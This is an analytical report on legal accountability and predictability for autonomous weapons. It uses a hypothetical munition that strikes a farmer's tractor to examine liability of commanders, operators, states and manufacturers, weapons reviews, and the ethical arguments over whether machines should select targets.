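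Criminal law can treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to act and was able to. However, according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), this equivalence seems to be limited to crimes defined by a result, such as causing a death. The Rome Statute defines its crimes of unlawful attack by conduct, such as directing or launching the attack, whether or not anyone dies. The parallel crimes under Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury, so a prosecutor has a better chance of convicting someone for an omission under that treaty.

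Even then, the munitions' operator in the tractor case is probably innocent. Article 57 of the protocol obliges soldiers to cancel an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, and she had no picture to show her this. The case against her would be much stronger if the munitions had sent her a clear image of a man on a tractor ten seconds before the dive and she had done nothing.

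An army could therefore protect its operators from prosecution by showing them less information. This should not protect the army itself, because a court examining the state's conduct could ask why the army did not give them a picture when it could have.

### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under **command responsibility**, set out for the ICC in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors have to establish that:

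- the accused had effective command and control over the forces concerned;
- those forces committed a crime;
- she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent it, to punish it, or to refer it to the authorities.

The charge against the commander in the tractor case fails on the second element. A munition cannot commit a crime, because it has no mens rea, and the operator who launched it did not commit one either, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The third element might be met, because "should have known" covers negligence, which Article 30 does not, and perhaps she should have asked about false matches but did not.

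Some writers would adapt the doctrine of command responsibility to machines. Boutin reports the argument that superiors should be punished if they fail to set proper limits on a weapon's use and unlawful attacks result, and suggests that a commander who neglects to find out how a system performs may be liable. This is a sensible description of a commander's duties, but it faces a serious objection as a reading of Article 28 of the Rome Statute, because Article 22 forbids the court to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and treating munitions as subordinates would do that. Legislators could instead create an offence of negligently deploying a weapon in national law, without amending the Statute.

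The doctrine still applies when the subordinate is human. If the tractor's commander was reckless and a national court treats her attack as a war crime, the general above her can be liable for knowing about her methods and letting them continue.

### People far from the battlefield

A programmer who deliberately wrote a profile to match farm tractors would be an easy case. Boutin thinks that prosecuting programmers for anything less than intentional wrongdoing would mostly be scapegoating, since an unlawful attack usually results from several design choices, human errors and circumstances that combine long after the programmer's work has ended. Prosecutors might call a programmer an accomplice if he knew that the profile falsely matched tractors but didn't intend it to. However, Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires someone who assists a crime to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it,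 and he had no such purpose.

The reviewer and the procuring official are even less directly connected to the crime. National law may treat concealing a test result as fraud or a breach of official duty, but if they only failed to ask the right question, they are unlikely to face more than discipline.

Yet procurement is one of the best moments to prevent such an error. Boutin notes that a state buying a weapon can test it and require proof of how well people can work with it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also sees procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews, according to UNODA's notice for a March 2026 briefing in Geneva. Criminal law is badly suited to policing this phase because there is not yet a victim or an attack. Administrative duties would work better, with a named official who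 must sign for each one.

### The state

A state acts through people, so a court has to decide whose acts count as the state's. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), the conduct of any state organ counts, and an army is an organ. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I adds that a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces. Neither rule requires a guilty individual, so an attack ordered by a commander counts as the state's act even if she committed no crime.

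Boutin asks whether conduct still belongs to the state if the operator had too little control over it. For weapons under human supervision, she thinks it arguably does under Article 4. The same should hold for the tractor munitions, because soldiers decided to release them and a state is responsible for that decision whatever the software did next. The Council of Europe report by Cottier (2023), *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, treats the weapon as a tool in human hands and likewise holds the state that used it ultimately responsible for a malfunction.

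But attribution does not establish a violation. An army must do everything feasible to verify a target, and one that did so and still hit a farmer may have broken no rule. The farmer's lawyers would therefore argue about precautions, such as whether the army could have tested the profile against farm machinery, fitted a camera link, or chosen a smaller area. Boutin adds that states must also ensure respect for the law of war during development and procurement, and that they can breach this duty before any damage occurs. A state that never tested the munitions over farmland would be in a weak position on both the precautions and the earlier duty.

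Even if the law is on the farmer's side, he may have no court in which to bring his claim. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so he cannot sue there himself. If the army was fighting rebels on its own territory, no foreign government would normally take up his claim. If the army was foreign, his own country's courts would usually have to dismiss the suit, since the ICJ ruled in 2012 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing such claims over Nazi crimes. The attacking state's courts may also reject his claim. German courts rejected compensation claims over the Kunduz strike, and in 2016 the country's highest civil court held that the ordinary rules on official liability did not cover military operations abroad.

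Responsibility is also hard to prove because the attacking army holds the test reports, the mission settings and any data the munition transmitted, and can classify all of them. International judges may draw inferences when one side controls the evidence, but a family with only a crater and a wrecked tractor still has to show that the army could feasibly have done more.

Remedies come late, if at all. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the ICJ in 1999 for invading it. It won in 2005, but the court awarded it 325 million dollars only in 2022. Iran sued the United States after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States settled in 1996 and paid 61.8 million dollars for the victims' families without admitting liability. Germany made voluntary payments of 5,000 dollars to the families of the Kunduz victims. When states do pay, it is usually because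 another government has pressed them or because they choose to.

### The manufacturer

The ICC can try only natural persons, so a case against a company has to be brought under national law. A product liability claim would probably allege that the profile was defective or that the maker failed to warn the buyer about tractors. Boutin thinks civil liability is better than criminal prosecution at encouraging careful design.

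The family would first have to show that the munition was defective. A weapon that meets its specification but misidentifies a few objects may not count as defective, particularly if the manufacturer disclosed the error rate and the army accepted it. Expert evidence on the software is expensive, and the code is secret. The manufacturer could also blame the commander for using its product over farmland.

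American law gives contractors further protection. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of but the government did not. All three conditions may be met in the tractor case. Families of the airliner's passengers sued both the government and the companies that had built the *Vincennes*'s combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992 because American law excludes claims that arise from combat.

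The rationale for these protections is that, without them, contractors would raise prices to cover the risk or refuse the work, and judges would have to second-guess military choices between accuracy, cost and speed. The rule in *Boyle* also gives a manufacturer a reason to disclose false matches, but it does not help the family if the government that received the warning is itself immune.

### *Mind the Gap* and the case for existing law

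*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, accepts that courts could convict someone who deliberately used a fully autonomous weapon to commit a crime. It argues that in most other cases, operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all escape liability. The report rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute, which would pay victims without condemning anyone, and calls for a ban on these weapons.

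The report's account of criminal liability for unintended attacks has held up well, and Bo's more detailed work largely supports it, but the report's conclusion is stronger than this evidence justifies. If nobody intended or foresaw the farmer's death, the lack of a conviction may be correct, as it would be if a shell had fallen short and killed the farmer. Autonomy creates a distinct legal problem only where a person who chose the same target would have been guilty and nobody involved in building or using the machine is.

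A soldier who recognises a farmer as a civilian and kills him commits murder. An autonomous munition can kill the same farmer without any person knowing he is a civilian, even if its sensors recorded everything a soldier would have needed to recognise him as one. How often this would happen depends on the weapon, and the published work is almost entirely legal analysis of hypothetical cases.

Opponents of new rules reply that existing law already applies in full. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Boutin is far more worried about accountability but still recommended enforcing current law before seeking a treaty, along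 with issuing guidance on how existing duties apply to these weapons and setting technical standards for testing and certification.

This reply is right that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, which nobody in the Geneva talks disputes, and that a state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told delegates in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That goes too far if it includes states, which can be responsible for releasing a weapon precisely because nobody could control it afterwards. But a rule that makes the state responsible does not give the farmer's family a court that will hear their claim, and opponents of new rules have said much less about that problem.

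### War torts

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons commit, meaning they would have to pay without proof that anyone was at fault. National law commonly distinguishes crimes, for which the state punishes a wrongdoer, from torts, for which the wrongdoer compensates the victim, though the same act can be both. Her proposal addresses a gap in international law, which has well-developed war crimes but no equivalent body of torts.

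The idea borrows from how the law treats unusually dangerous activities. If a company stores explosives and they blow up, many legal systems make it pay for the damage however careful it was. A 1972 treaty provides an international precedent by making a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed there in 1978.

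In the tractor case, strict liability would make what the commander knew irrelevant. The parties might still dispute whether there was a violation, since that can depend on whether the army took feasible precautions. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), Crootof extended the proposal to lawful acts of war that harm civilians, with or without autonomous weapons. The family would then have to prove only that the army's munition killed the farmer.

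The wider version has a simpler test and a better justification, because the family of a farmer killed by a human pilot's honest mistake has the same claim to support as the family of one killed by software. But the wider version would cost states far more, so they are less likely to accept it. Boutin notes that strict liability for states would require a new treaty, which states at the Geneva talks have not agreed to negotiate.

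The family can also receive a payment without learning who was at fault, if anyone was. Rich states might treat the payment as a fee for using unreliable weapons. Crootof's proposal is best understood as an addition to criminal law, since a reckless commander should still stand trial even if her government has paid.

### Investigations and records

Every route to responsibility except strict liability depends on establishing what people knew and could have done. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), which Bo wrote with Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin, separates two tasks that people tend to conflate under the word "accountability". Investigators first have to establish that there was a violation, which requires agreement on what the law expects of those who develop and use the weapon. Then they have to trace the violation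 to a state or a person. A technical failure that nobody can reconstruct obstructs both tasks.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations, and to act on the results. It does not expressly require them to keep records. The July 2026 draft came closer. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39(c) of that draft as requiring a weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable. The group changed the draft again before adopting it, and Human Rights Watch thought the final report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

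It is debatable how much the duty to investigate would add. States already have to suppress violations by their forces, and according to the UN's automatic transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the obligations phrased with "must" only reflect existing law. Its delegate also insisted that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A state could comply fully with such a text by holding an internal inquiry and telling the farmer's family nothing.

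Internal reports could change who is liable for later deaths. Suppose investigators find that a munition mistook a tractor's engine for a tank's and send the finding to every unit that uses the weapon. A commander who then launches it over farmland can no longer claim she was unaware of the risk, and under Additional Protocol I that may be enough to convict her. For this to work, the army has to keep the target profile, the software version, the mission settings, any sensor data the munition sent back, and a record of who received each warning.

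The main routes in the tractor case are these, assuming that the farmer died.

| Actor | Legal route | Thing to be proved | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent and knowledge at the ICC; at least recklessness under Additional Protocol I | She was aiming at tanks and may not have known about the false matches |
| Commander's superior | Command responsibility | A crime by forces under his control that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A munition cannot commit a crime |
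| Operator | War crime by launching, or by failing to recall | Knowledge that the target was civilian, and a duty and ability to stop the attack | She had no picture, and liability for omissions at the ICC is doubtful |
| Programmer | War crime as perpetrator or accomplice | Intent to bring about or assist an unlawful attack | He worked long before the attack and had no such purpose |
| Reviewer and procuring official | National criminal or disciplinary law | Concealment or neglect of an official duty | Weak evidence of who knew what; discipline is up to their employer |
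| State | State responsibility | That its forces attacked, and that the attack or the preparation for it broke a rule | No court open to the family, and the state holds the evidence |
| Manufacturer | Product liability in national courts | A defect or a missing warning that caused the death | Contractor defences, secrecy and cost |

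## Predictability as the test of a lawful weapon

Whether the state broke the law when its munition killed the farmer depends largely on what its army could have foreseen before the launch. A commander can direct an attack at a military objective only if she knows roughly what her weapon will hit. She needs a similar forecast to judge proportionality and take precautions. The ICRC therefore called predictability and reliability essential to complying with the law of war in a working paper (2019).

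With an autonomous weapon, the user has to make these forecasts earlier. States and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but the ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), treats each strike on a target as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. It therefore wants the user to assess every possible strike at activation, allowing for any changes she can reasonably foresee. If several strikes serve one military aim, such as destroying an air-defence system, she may consider that aim when weighing the advantage of each. Otherwise, each strike has to be justifiable on its own.

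### Four related terms

Predictability is how far people can anticipate a weapon's behaviour and effects in the circumstances of its use. Lawyers and diplomats often mention it alongside three other properties.

| Term | What it describes | In the tractor case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How far people can anticipate what the weapon will do | Whether the commander could foresee that farm machinery might trigger an attack |
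| Reliability | How consistently the weapon works as intended | How often the munitions attack tanks and leave other vehicles alone |
| Explainability | Whether people can give the reasons for a particular output | Which features of the tractor's heat and outline produced the match |
| Traceability | Whether people can reconstruct the data and decisions behind an outcome | Which version of the profile was running, with which settings and on whose order |

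A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. A munition that attacked every tractor it met would be perfectly predictable but very unreliable. Testers who have tried a neural network on thousands of similar vehicles may be able to predict its error rate well without being able to explain any single error. A stored log can make an attack on a tractor traceable even if nobody can explain it.

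*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, his address to the Geneva delegates in April 2016, the ethicist Wendell Wallach defines a predictable weapon as one that behaves as anticipated, within the limits of its task, and achieves "the intended result". His definition therefore includes reliability. The first definition is more useful to a lawyer, because a commander who knows that her weapon will fail in a certain place can decide not to use it there.

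Campaigners want explainability to be a separate legal requirement. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a rule that would prohibit some kinds of system and make the rest easier for weapons reviewers and courts to examine.

### Technical and operational predictability

A weapon can perform exactly as it did in tests and still surprise its user. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, distinguishes two kinds of predictability. **Technical predictability** is how consistently a system performs as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. **Operational predictability** is how well people can anticipate what the system will do on a mission. Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone works flawlessly, its users cannot know what it will find, so they cannot know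 exactly what it will do.

All autonomous weapons are operationally unpredictable to some degree, because armies use them to find targets that nobody has yet located. The munitions in the tractor case may still have been technically predictable, if they mistook tractors for tanks no more often than they had in tests. The commander could then have known the error rate without knowing whether a tractor would cross the munitions' path.

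The target's legal status can also change during a mission. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it this way, and a weapon that recognises that type of vehicle perfectly may strike it an hour after it returns to civilian use. Tanks, warships and military radars rarely change status. The ICRC calls such things military objectives "by nature" and wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to them. This limit would not have saved the farmer, because the tractor munitions had "tank" as their target type and so would have complied with it.

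### The same software in two areas

Suppose that the munitions recognise 90% of the tanks they examine and mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. These rates are invented, but they show how much depends on where the commander sends the weapon. In a wide area with 4 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, the expected numbers are:

$$\text{right attacks} = 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6 \qquad \text{wrong attacks} = 0.01 \times 200 = 2$$

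About 36% of the attacks (2 out of 5.6) would be wrong, even though the software correctly classifies 99% of the civilian vehicles, because those vehicles far outnumber the tanks. If the commander chooses a smaller area with the same 4 tanks but only 20 civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.2 and their share to about 5%. The software is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the limit the commander set.

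The calculation assumes that the munitions examine every vehicle exactly once, that there are enough of them to attack everything that matches, and that the error rates are the same in both areas. It also assumes that all 4 tanks are in the smaller area. The table shows what happens if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | False-match rate | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
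|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 4 | 200 | 1% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Small | 4 | 20 | 1% | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Small, with most tanks elsewhere | 1 | 20 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Small, with vehicles that resemble tanks more | 4 | 20 | 5% | 3.6 | 1.0 | 22% |

A smaller area means fewer wrong attacks if it contains fewer civilian vehicles and the false-match rate stays the same. But the share of attacks that are wrong falls only if the commander excludes a larger proportion of the civilian vehicles than of the tanks. If both were spread evenly across the farmland, cutting the area to a tenth would leave the share at 36%. To lower it, she needs intelligence about where the tanks are.

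The time limit matters too, because the munitions circle for two hours and may examine the same vehicle repeatedly. If they examine each vehicle ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, the chance of a false match for any one civilian vehicle rises to 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). In the wide area, the expected result is about 19 wrong attacks and 4 right ones, if the army has launched that many munitions. If the errors depend only on the vehicle, so that the same few tractors match every time, the extra passes do not raise the chance of a false match. The actual risk is probably somewhere in between, since the angle of view and the heat of the engine change from one pass to the next.

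### What a weapons review can establish

The best time to discover such problems is before an army buys the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether the protocol or any other rule of international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States carry out these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them.

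The words "some or all" mean that a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. The reviewer in the tractor case could have approved the munitions for open desert but not for farmland. Such a condition works only if the commander knows about it. According to the ICRC, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected circumstances of use, so a weapon bought for one kind of war may later be used in another that no reviewer considered.

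Testing can show how often a weapon makes errors of a known kind. If the munitions encounter 299 civilian vehicles without a false match, testers can be 95% confident that the false-match rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 vehicles without an error. Both results apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test, so testing with cars and lorries in summer shows little about the error rate for tractors in winter.

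DoD's manual on developmental testing, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), warns that opaque software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Enemies make this problem worse by deliberately creating conditions that nobody tested, for example by feeding a sensor false signals. The ICRC therefore considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

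Reviewers can also examine how a system reaches its results. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) wants to make reviews more systematic by borrowing from the theory of knowledge, as the tracking condition does. She describes a soldier who correctly identifies someone as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The soldier is right by luck, since the charity treats fighters too. She also imagines a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact with the operator and the intelligence source, the camera alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. Reviewers could make such withdrawal a condition of approval. That condition would not have helped the farmer, because the munitions had relied on heat and outline from the start and had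 not lost any other source of information.

Learning systems are harder to review because their behaviour may change after the reviewer approves them. According to the ICRC, a state must conduct a new review whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Wallach pointed out that even an ordinary software repair can change a system's behaviour in ways that only retesting would reveal, and he considered it impossible to retest a system that is constantly learning. An army can avoid this difficulty by letting the software learn only between missions and testing each version before use. But the weapon would then lose some of the benefit of adapting during a battle, and the army might have to repeat its tests very often.

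### The ICRC's case for a ban

The ICRC thinks reviews are necessary but not sufficient, because states disagree about what the existing rules require. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was already the first recommendation in its earlier position statement (ICRC, 2022).

The law of war already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users either cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues on this basis that an opaque autonomous weapon can be indiscriminate. If its design prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining what it does, they cannot direct it at anything in particular, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

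The ICRC is most worried about weapons that learn after an attack has begun, because they may use force in circumstances that the user did not foresee. Swarms raise a similar concern, because machines that react to one another can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any of them. A commander could at best estimate the probability of different behaviors, based on what she expects the swarm to encounter. The ICRC doubts that she could direct the swarm or limit its effects on that basis.

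A commander can use a weapon in an indiscriminate attack even if the weapon is not indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC gives an example close to the tractor case, in which someone activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC would call this attack indiscriminate, and would say the same if the user did not know whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger the weapon. By this standard, the attack on the tractor was probably unlawful even if nobody had told the commander about the false matches, although her ignorance could protect her from a criminal conviction.

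The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose design makes their effects too hard to understand, predict and explain. It also wants the treaty to ban the use of any autonomous weapon in circumstances where the user cannot understand, predict and explain its effects. The Geneva drafts contained related language, but negotiators removed some of the wording on predictability in 2026.

Part of this argument is too broad, because artillery officers also rely on probabilities and artillery is not indiscriminate by nature. The relevant difference is how well people know the probabilities. Gunners have firing tables based on many test shots, and the physics does not change between the test range and the battlefield. For a swarm or a learning system, the probabilities may come from conditions unlike those of the attack. The comparison with blind firing fits a weapon much better when its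 error rate in the conditions of the attack is unknown than when it is well established.

It is also unclear why a weapon must be explainable if its users can predict what it will do. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) starts from this problem and asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Explanations are most useful when the surroundings change. If engineers know that a target profile responds to engine heat, they can foresee that the weapon might mistake tractors for targets before testing it on any. If they know only that the profile passed its tests, they have to hope that the next place is similar to where it was tested. Explainability is therefore very important for a weapon that an army might use anywhere, and less so for one that it has tested thoroughly for one narrow setting.

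### Using an unpredictable weapon under restrictions

Miller thinks that unpredictability reduces human control without necessarily eliminating it. In his view, control is a matter of degree, so the real question is whether the remaining control is morally acceptable. That depends on several features of the weapon and the mission:

- whether the weapon can learn during a mission;
- how much harm its payload can do;
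- how far it can travel and fire;
- how good its sensor data are;
- whether civilians are nearby.

Miller imagines a small drone that flies a few kilometres in good conditions and attacks at very short range, in trench warfare in an area that civilians fled long ago. Even if nobody can predict exactly what such a drone will do, the harm it can do is limited. He adds, more hesitantly, that it may matter what is at stake, for example whether a country is fighting for its existence. This condition would be dangerous in a treaty, because most governments at war can persuade themselves that they meet it.

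Miller would still prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human supervision, and he supports a precautionary principle for technology whose dangers people do not yet understand. His list has a lot in common with the ICRC's restrictions. The ICRC wants the autonomous weapons it would not ban to be limited in area, duration and number of strikes, used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and supervised by a person who can intervene. It would reject even the smaller area in the worked example, because that area contains 20 civilian vehicles.

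Miller and the ICRC disagree most clearly about opaque learning systems. Miller might allow one in an empty area if it has stopped learning before the mission, whereas the ICRC would ban it if people could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Miller has the better argument about a single, well-controlled mission, because a weapon with nothing civilian within its reach cannot attack a civilian, however its software behaves. It could still attack a soldier who is trying to surrender, so the mission would also have to exclude targets whose legal protection can change in seconds.

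The ICRC has the better argument about what armies are likely to do over time. It notes that militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, in places without civilians, and that these limits are already loosening. An army that owns a weapon suited only to empty trenches may be tempted to use it in a village when the front moves. A ban on the weapon would prevent that, while a condition on its use depends on the commander's restraint.

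A commander may also have to choose a different weapon. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the army in the tractor case also had munitions that sent back a live picture, it may have been obliged to use those.

### Predictability as the overriding test

Wallach's statement raises the possibility of making predictability the overriding test, so that negotiators would ban weapons above a certain level of unpredictability and allow the rest. One advantage is that such a test would apply to any technology, including weapons that no one has invented yet. It would also build on legal rules that every government in Geneva already accepts, and delegates would not have to agree on what "meaningful" human control means.

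Wallach told the delegates that weapons can only be more or less predictable, because nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. He listed several ways complex systems fail, including human error, design flaws, "normal accidents" in which nobody does anything wrong, and rare events whose likelihood people misjudge or never consider. He based his argument on general systems theory rather than tests of particular weapons, and his description fits swarms and learning systems better than munitions with a fixed profile.

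Negotiators would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow, and the answer depends on what the weapon can destroy. Wallach noted that people often measure risk as the probability of a bad event times its consequences. Suppose a sentry gun has a 1% chance per mission of wrongly killing two people, and an autonomous missile has a 0.001% chance of wrongly killing 100,000. The missile is a thousand times less likely to go wrong, but its expected toll is 1 death per mission, compared with 0.02 for the gun. A test based on predictability alone would favour the missile. Wallach wanted to prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear warheads, however rarely they might fail.

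Predictability is also hard to measure. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, said it was unclear how anyone could measure and enforce thresholds of predictability. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) concluded in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the environment and on how well the users understand the system. A certificate that a weapon is "95% predictable" would therefore mean very little without a description of the environment, the mission and the users.

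Some failures are foreseeable only in a general way. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox of "known unknowns" for responsibility, in which nobody could anticipate the particular failure but everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail. If this general knowledge were enough to make a weapon unlawful, all autonomous weapons and most other complex weapons would be unlawful. But armies would have a reason not to investigate if only specific knowledge counted. The ICRC's standard is a reasonable middle course because it requires users to find out what else could trigger the weapon where they want to use it.

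Predictability works better as a minimum condition than as the overriding test. A commander who cannot predict roughly what her weapon will attack should not launch it. Even if she can, she still has to decide whether the attack is lawful and right. Wallach also treated unpredictability as one of several legal and ethical reasons for a broad prohibition.

### What the test cannot measure

An accurate forecast does not show how much harm is acceptable. In the smaller area, the commander can expect to destroy 3.6 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, but the rule of proportionality does not specify how much civilian harm destroying a tank can justify. A low expected number of wrong attacks also does not excuse a failure to verify targets. The ICRC argues that such legal judgements involve values as well as facts, so no formula can fully replace them.

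An average error rate can also hide who is at risk. Suppose 20 of the 200 civilian vehicles in the wide area are tractors, and the munitions mistake 10% of tractors for tanks but never mistake anything else. The average false-match rate is still 1%, and the expected number of wrong attacks is still 2, but farmers now bear all the risk. A reviewer who sees only the average would make the same decision about both versions of the weapon.

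Better tests could reveal this pattern, but no test of predictability can show whether exposing farmers to the risk is fair, or whether a machine should select people as targets at all. Some critics oppose letting machines do this even when the weapon does exactly what its users expect.

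## Moral and social objections that remain when a weapon is predictable

A hypothetical version of the tractor case, with invented figures, shows which objections would survive better engineering. Engineers have replaced the munitions with a much better model, which finds and attacks enemy soldiers as well as tanks. Over a long record of use, it has hit civilians by mistake in 1 attack out of 100, compared with 3 out of 100 for the army's own soldiers. Commanders know these figures and the conditions in which they hold. The objection that machines should not select people to kill would keep its full force, even though complaints about errors would lose most of theirs.

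### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, warned its Human Rights Council in 2013 that letting robots kill people "may denigrate the value of life itself". Heyns (2017) later called this "death by algorithm" and thought it challenged assumptions built into the world's legal, ethical and religious systems. In the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with independent experts, the central idea is that it matters how people die, and not just whether they die. The argument runs roughly as follows:

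1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill her.
2. To respect it, whoever decides to kill her must grasp what taking a life means and consider whether there is another way.
3. An autonomous weapon can do neither, because it only compares sensor readings with a profile.
4. When the weapon selects her, no human being decides to kill her in particular.
5. Therefore nobody gives her the respect that others owe her, and killing her this way is wrong even if she is a lawful target.

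Heyns told delegates in Geneva in 2016 that autonomous weapons reduce their targets to objects: "They become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's related view that justice "itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" because it depends on human reason. Asaro's point applies better to a courtroom than to a battlefield. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier is not judging that person's guilt, since the law makes enemy soldiers targets because they belong to the other army.

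The ICRC thinks these concerns are most acute for weapons that target people directly, and that they might rule out such weapons altogether. But a munition that destroys a tank usually kills the crew too. If killing soldiers in a trench because they match a target profile is an affront to them, it is hard to see why killing a tank crew because their vehicle matches one is not.

### Artillery, mines and thoughtless soldiers

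An artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, and gunners often fire at map coordinates without seeing anyone. A defender of the argument can answer that a person chose where and when to fire, but a crew that shells a wood in case enemy troops are hiding there has not considered anyone in particular. Shelling the wood is as wrong as releasing the munitions if respect requires attention to each victim. If respect only requires somebody to understand that people will die, a commander who releases the munitions can meet that requirement too.

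Mines are an easier case for defenders of the dignity argument, who can say that anti-personnel mines also violate dignity. The ICRC notes that the US military's law-of-war manual describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Whoever lays a mine does not know who will set it off. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the ban is weak evidence for the dignity argument because campaigners won it by documenting what mines did to people.

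Soldiers who kill without reflection are a harder problem for the argument. Some fire out of habit or fear, and some out of hatred. If the second premise requires a killer to actually weigh the victim's life, a great many human killings do not meet it. If it requires only the ability to do so, the victim gains nothing from that ability when the soldier does not use it. And a soldier who understands the worth of a life and enjoys ending it surely insults his victim more than a machine could.

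These comparisons weaken the claim that autonomous weapons wrong their victims in a way that ordinary weapons never do, though they do not refute the argument. An army that uses an autonomous weapon loses the chance that somebody will stop and think.

### Heller's critique and the 2025 reply

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. He thinks critics compare machines with an idealised human being. Some critics believe that whoever decides to kill must be able to suffer for it and risk their own life. Others expect machines to break the law because they lack understanding and compassion.

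Heller argues that the weapon decides nothing, because people determine which kinds of people and objects it will attack and the weapon carries out their decision. He admits that they cannot know every target in advance, but says the same is true when forces use Captor, a naval mine that launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and when soldiers practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at places where an enemy may be hiding.

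Heller then argues that people are overconfident, rely on stereotypes and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Training in statistical reasoning has had some success with simple tasks, but researchers have mostly not tested it in complex settings. He considers some central parts of distinction, such as identifying combatants and recognising surrender, to be "little more than object recognition". He concludes that for compliance with the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution".

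Elke Schwarz, the political theorist who doubts that people can keep control of AI weapons, and Neil Renic, an ethicist of war, replied in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025. They deny that critics romanticise people. In their view, the law of war presupposes human beings who are flawed but understand what it means to kill, and a machine without that understanding has no place in it. They accept that older weapons also put distance between a person's intention and the result. But they expect AI weapons to use a much broader set of parameters to select targets than Captor does, and they argue that a soldier who practises reconnaissance by fire still understands the act.

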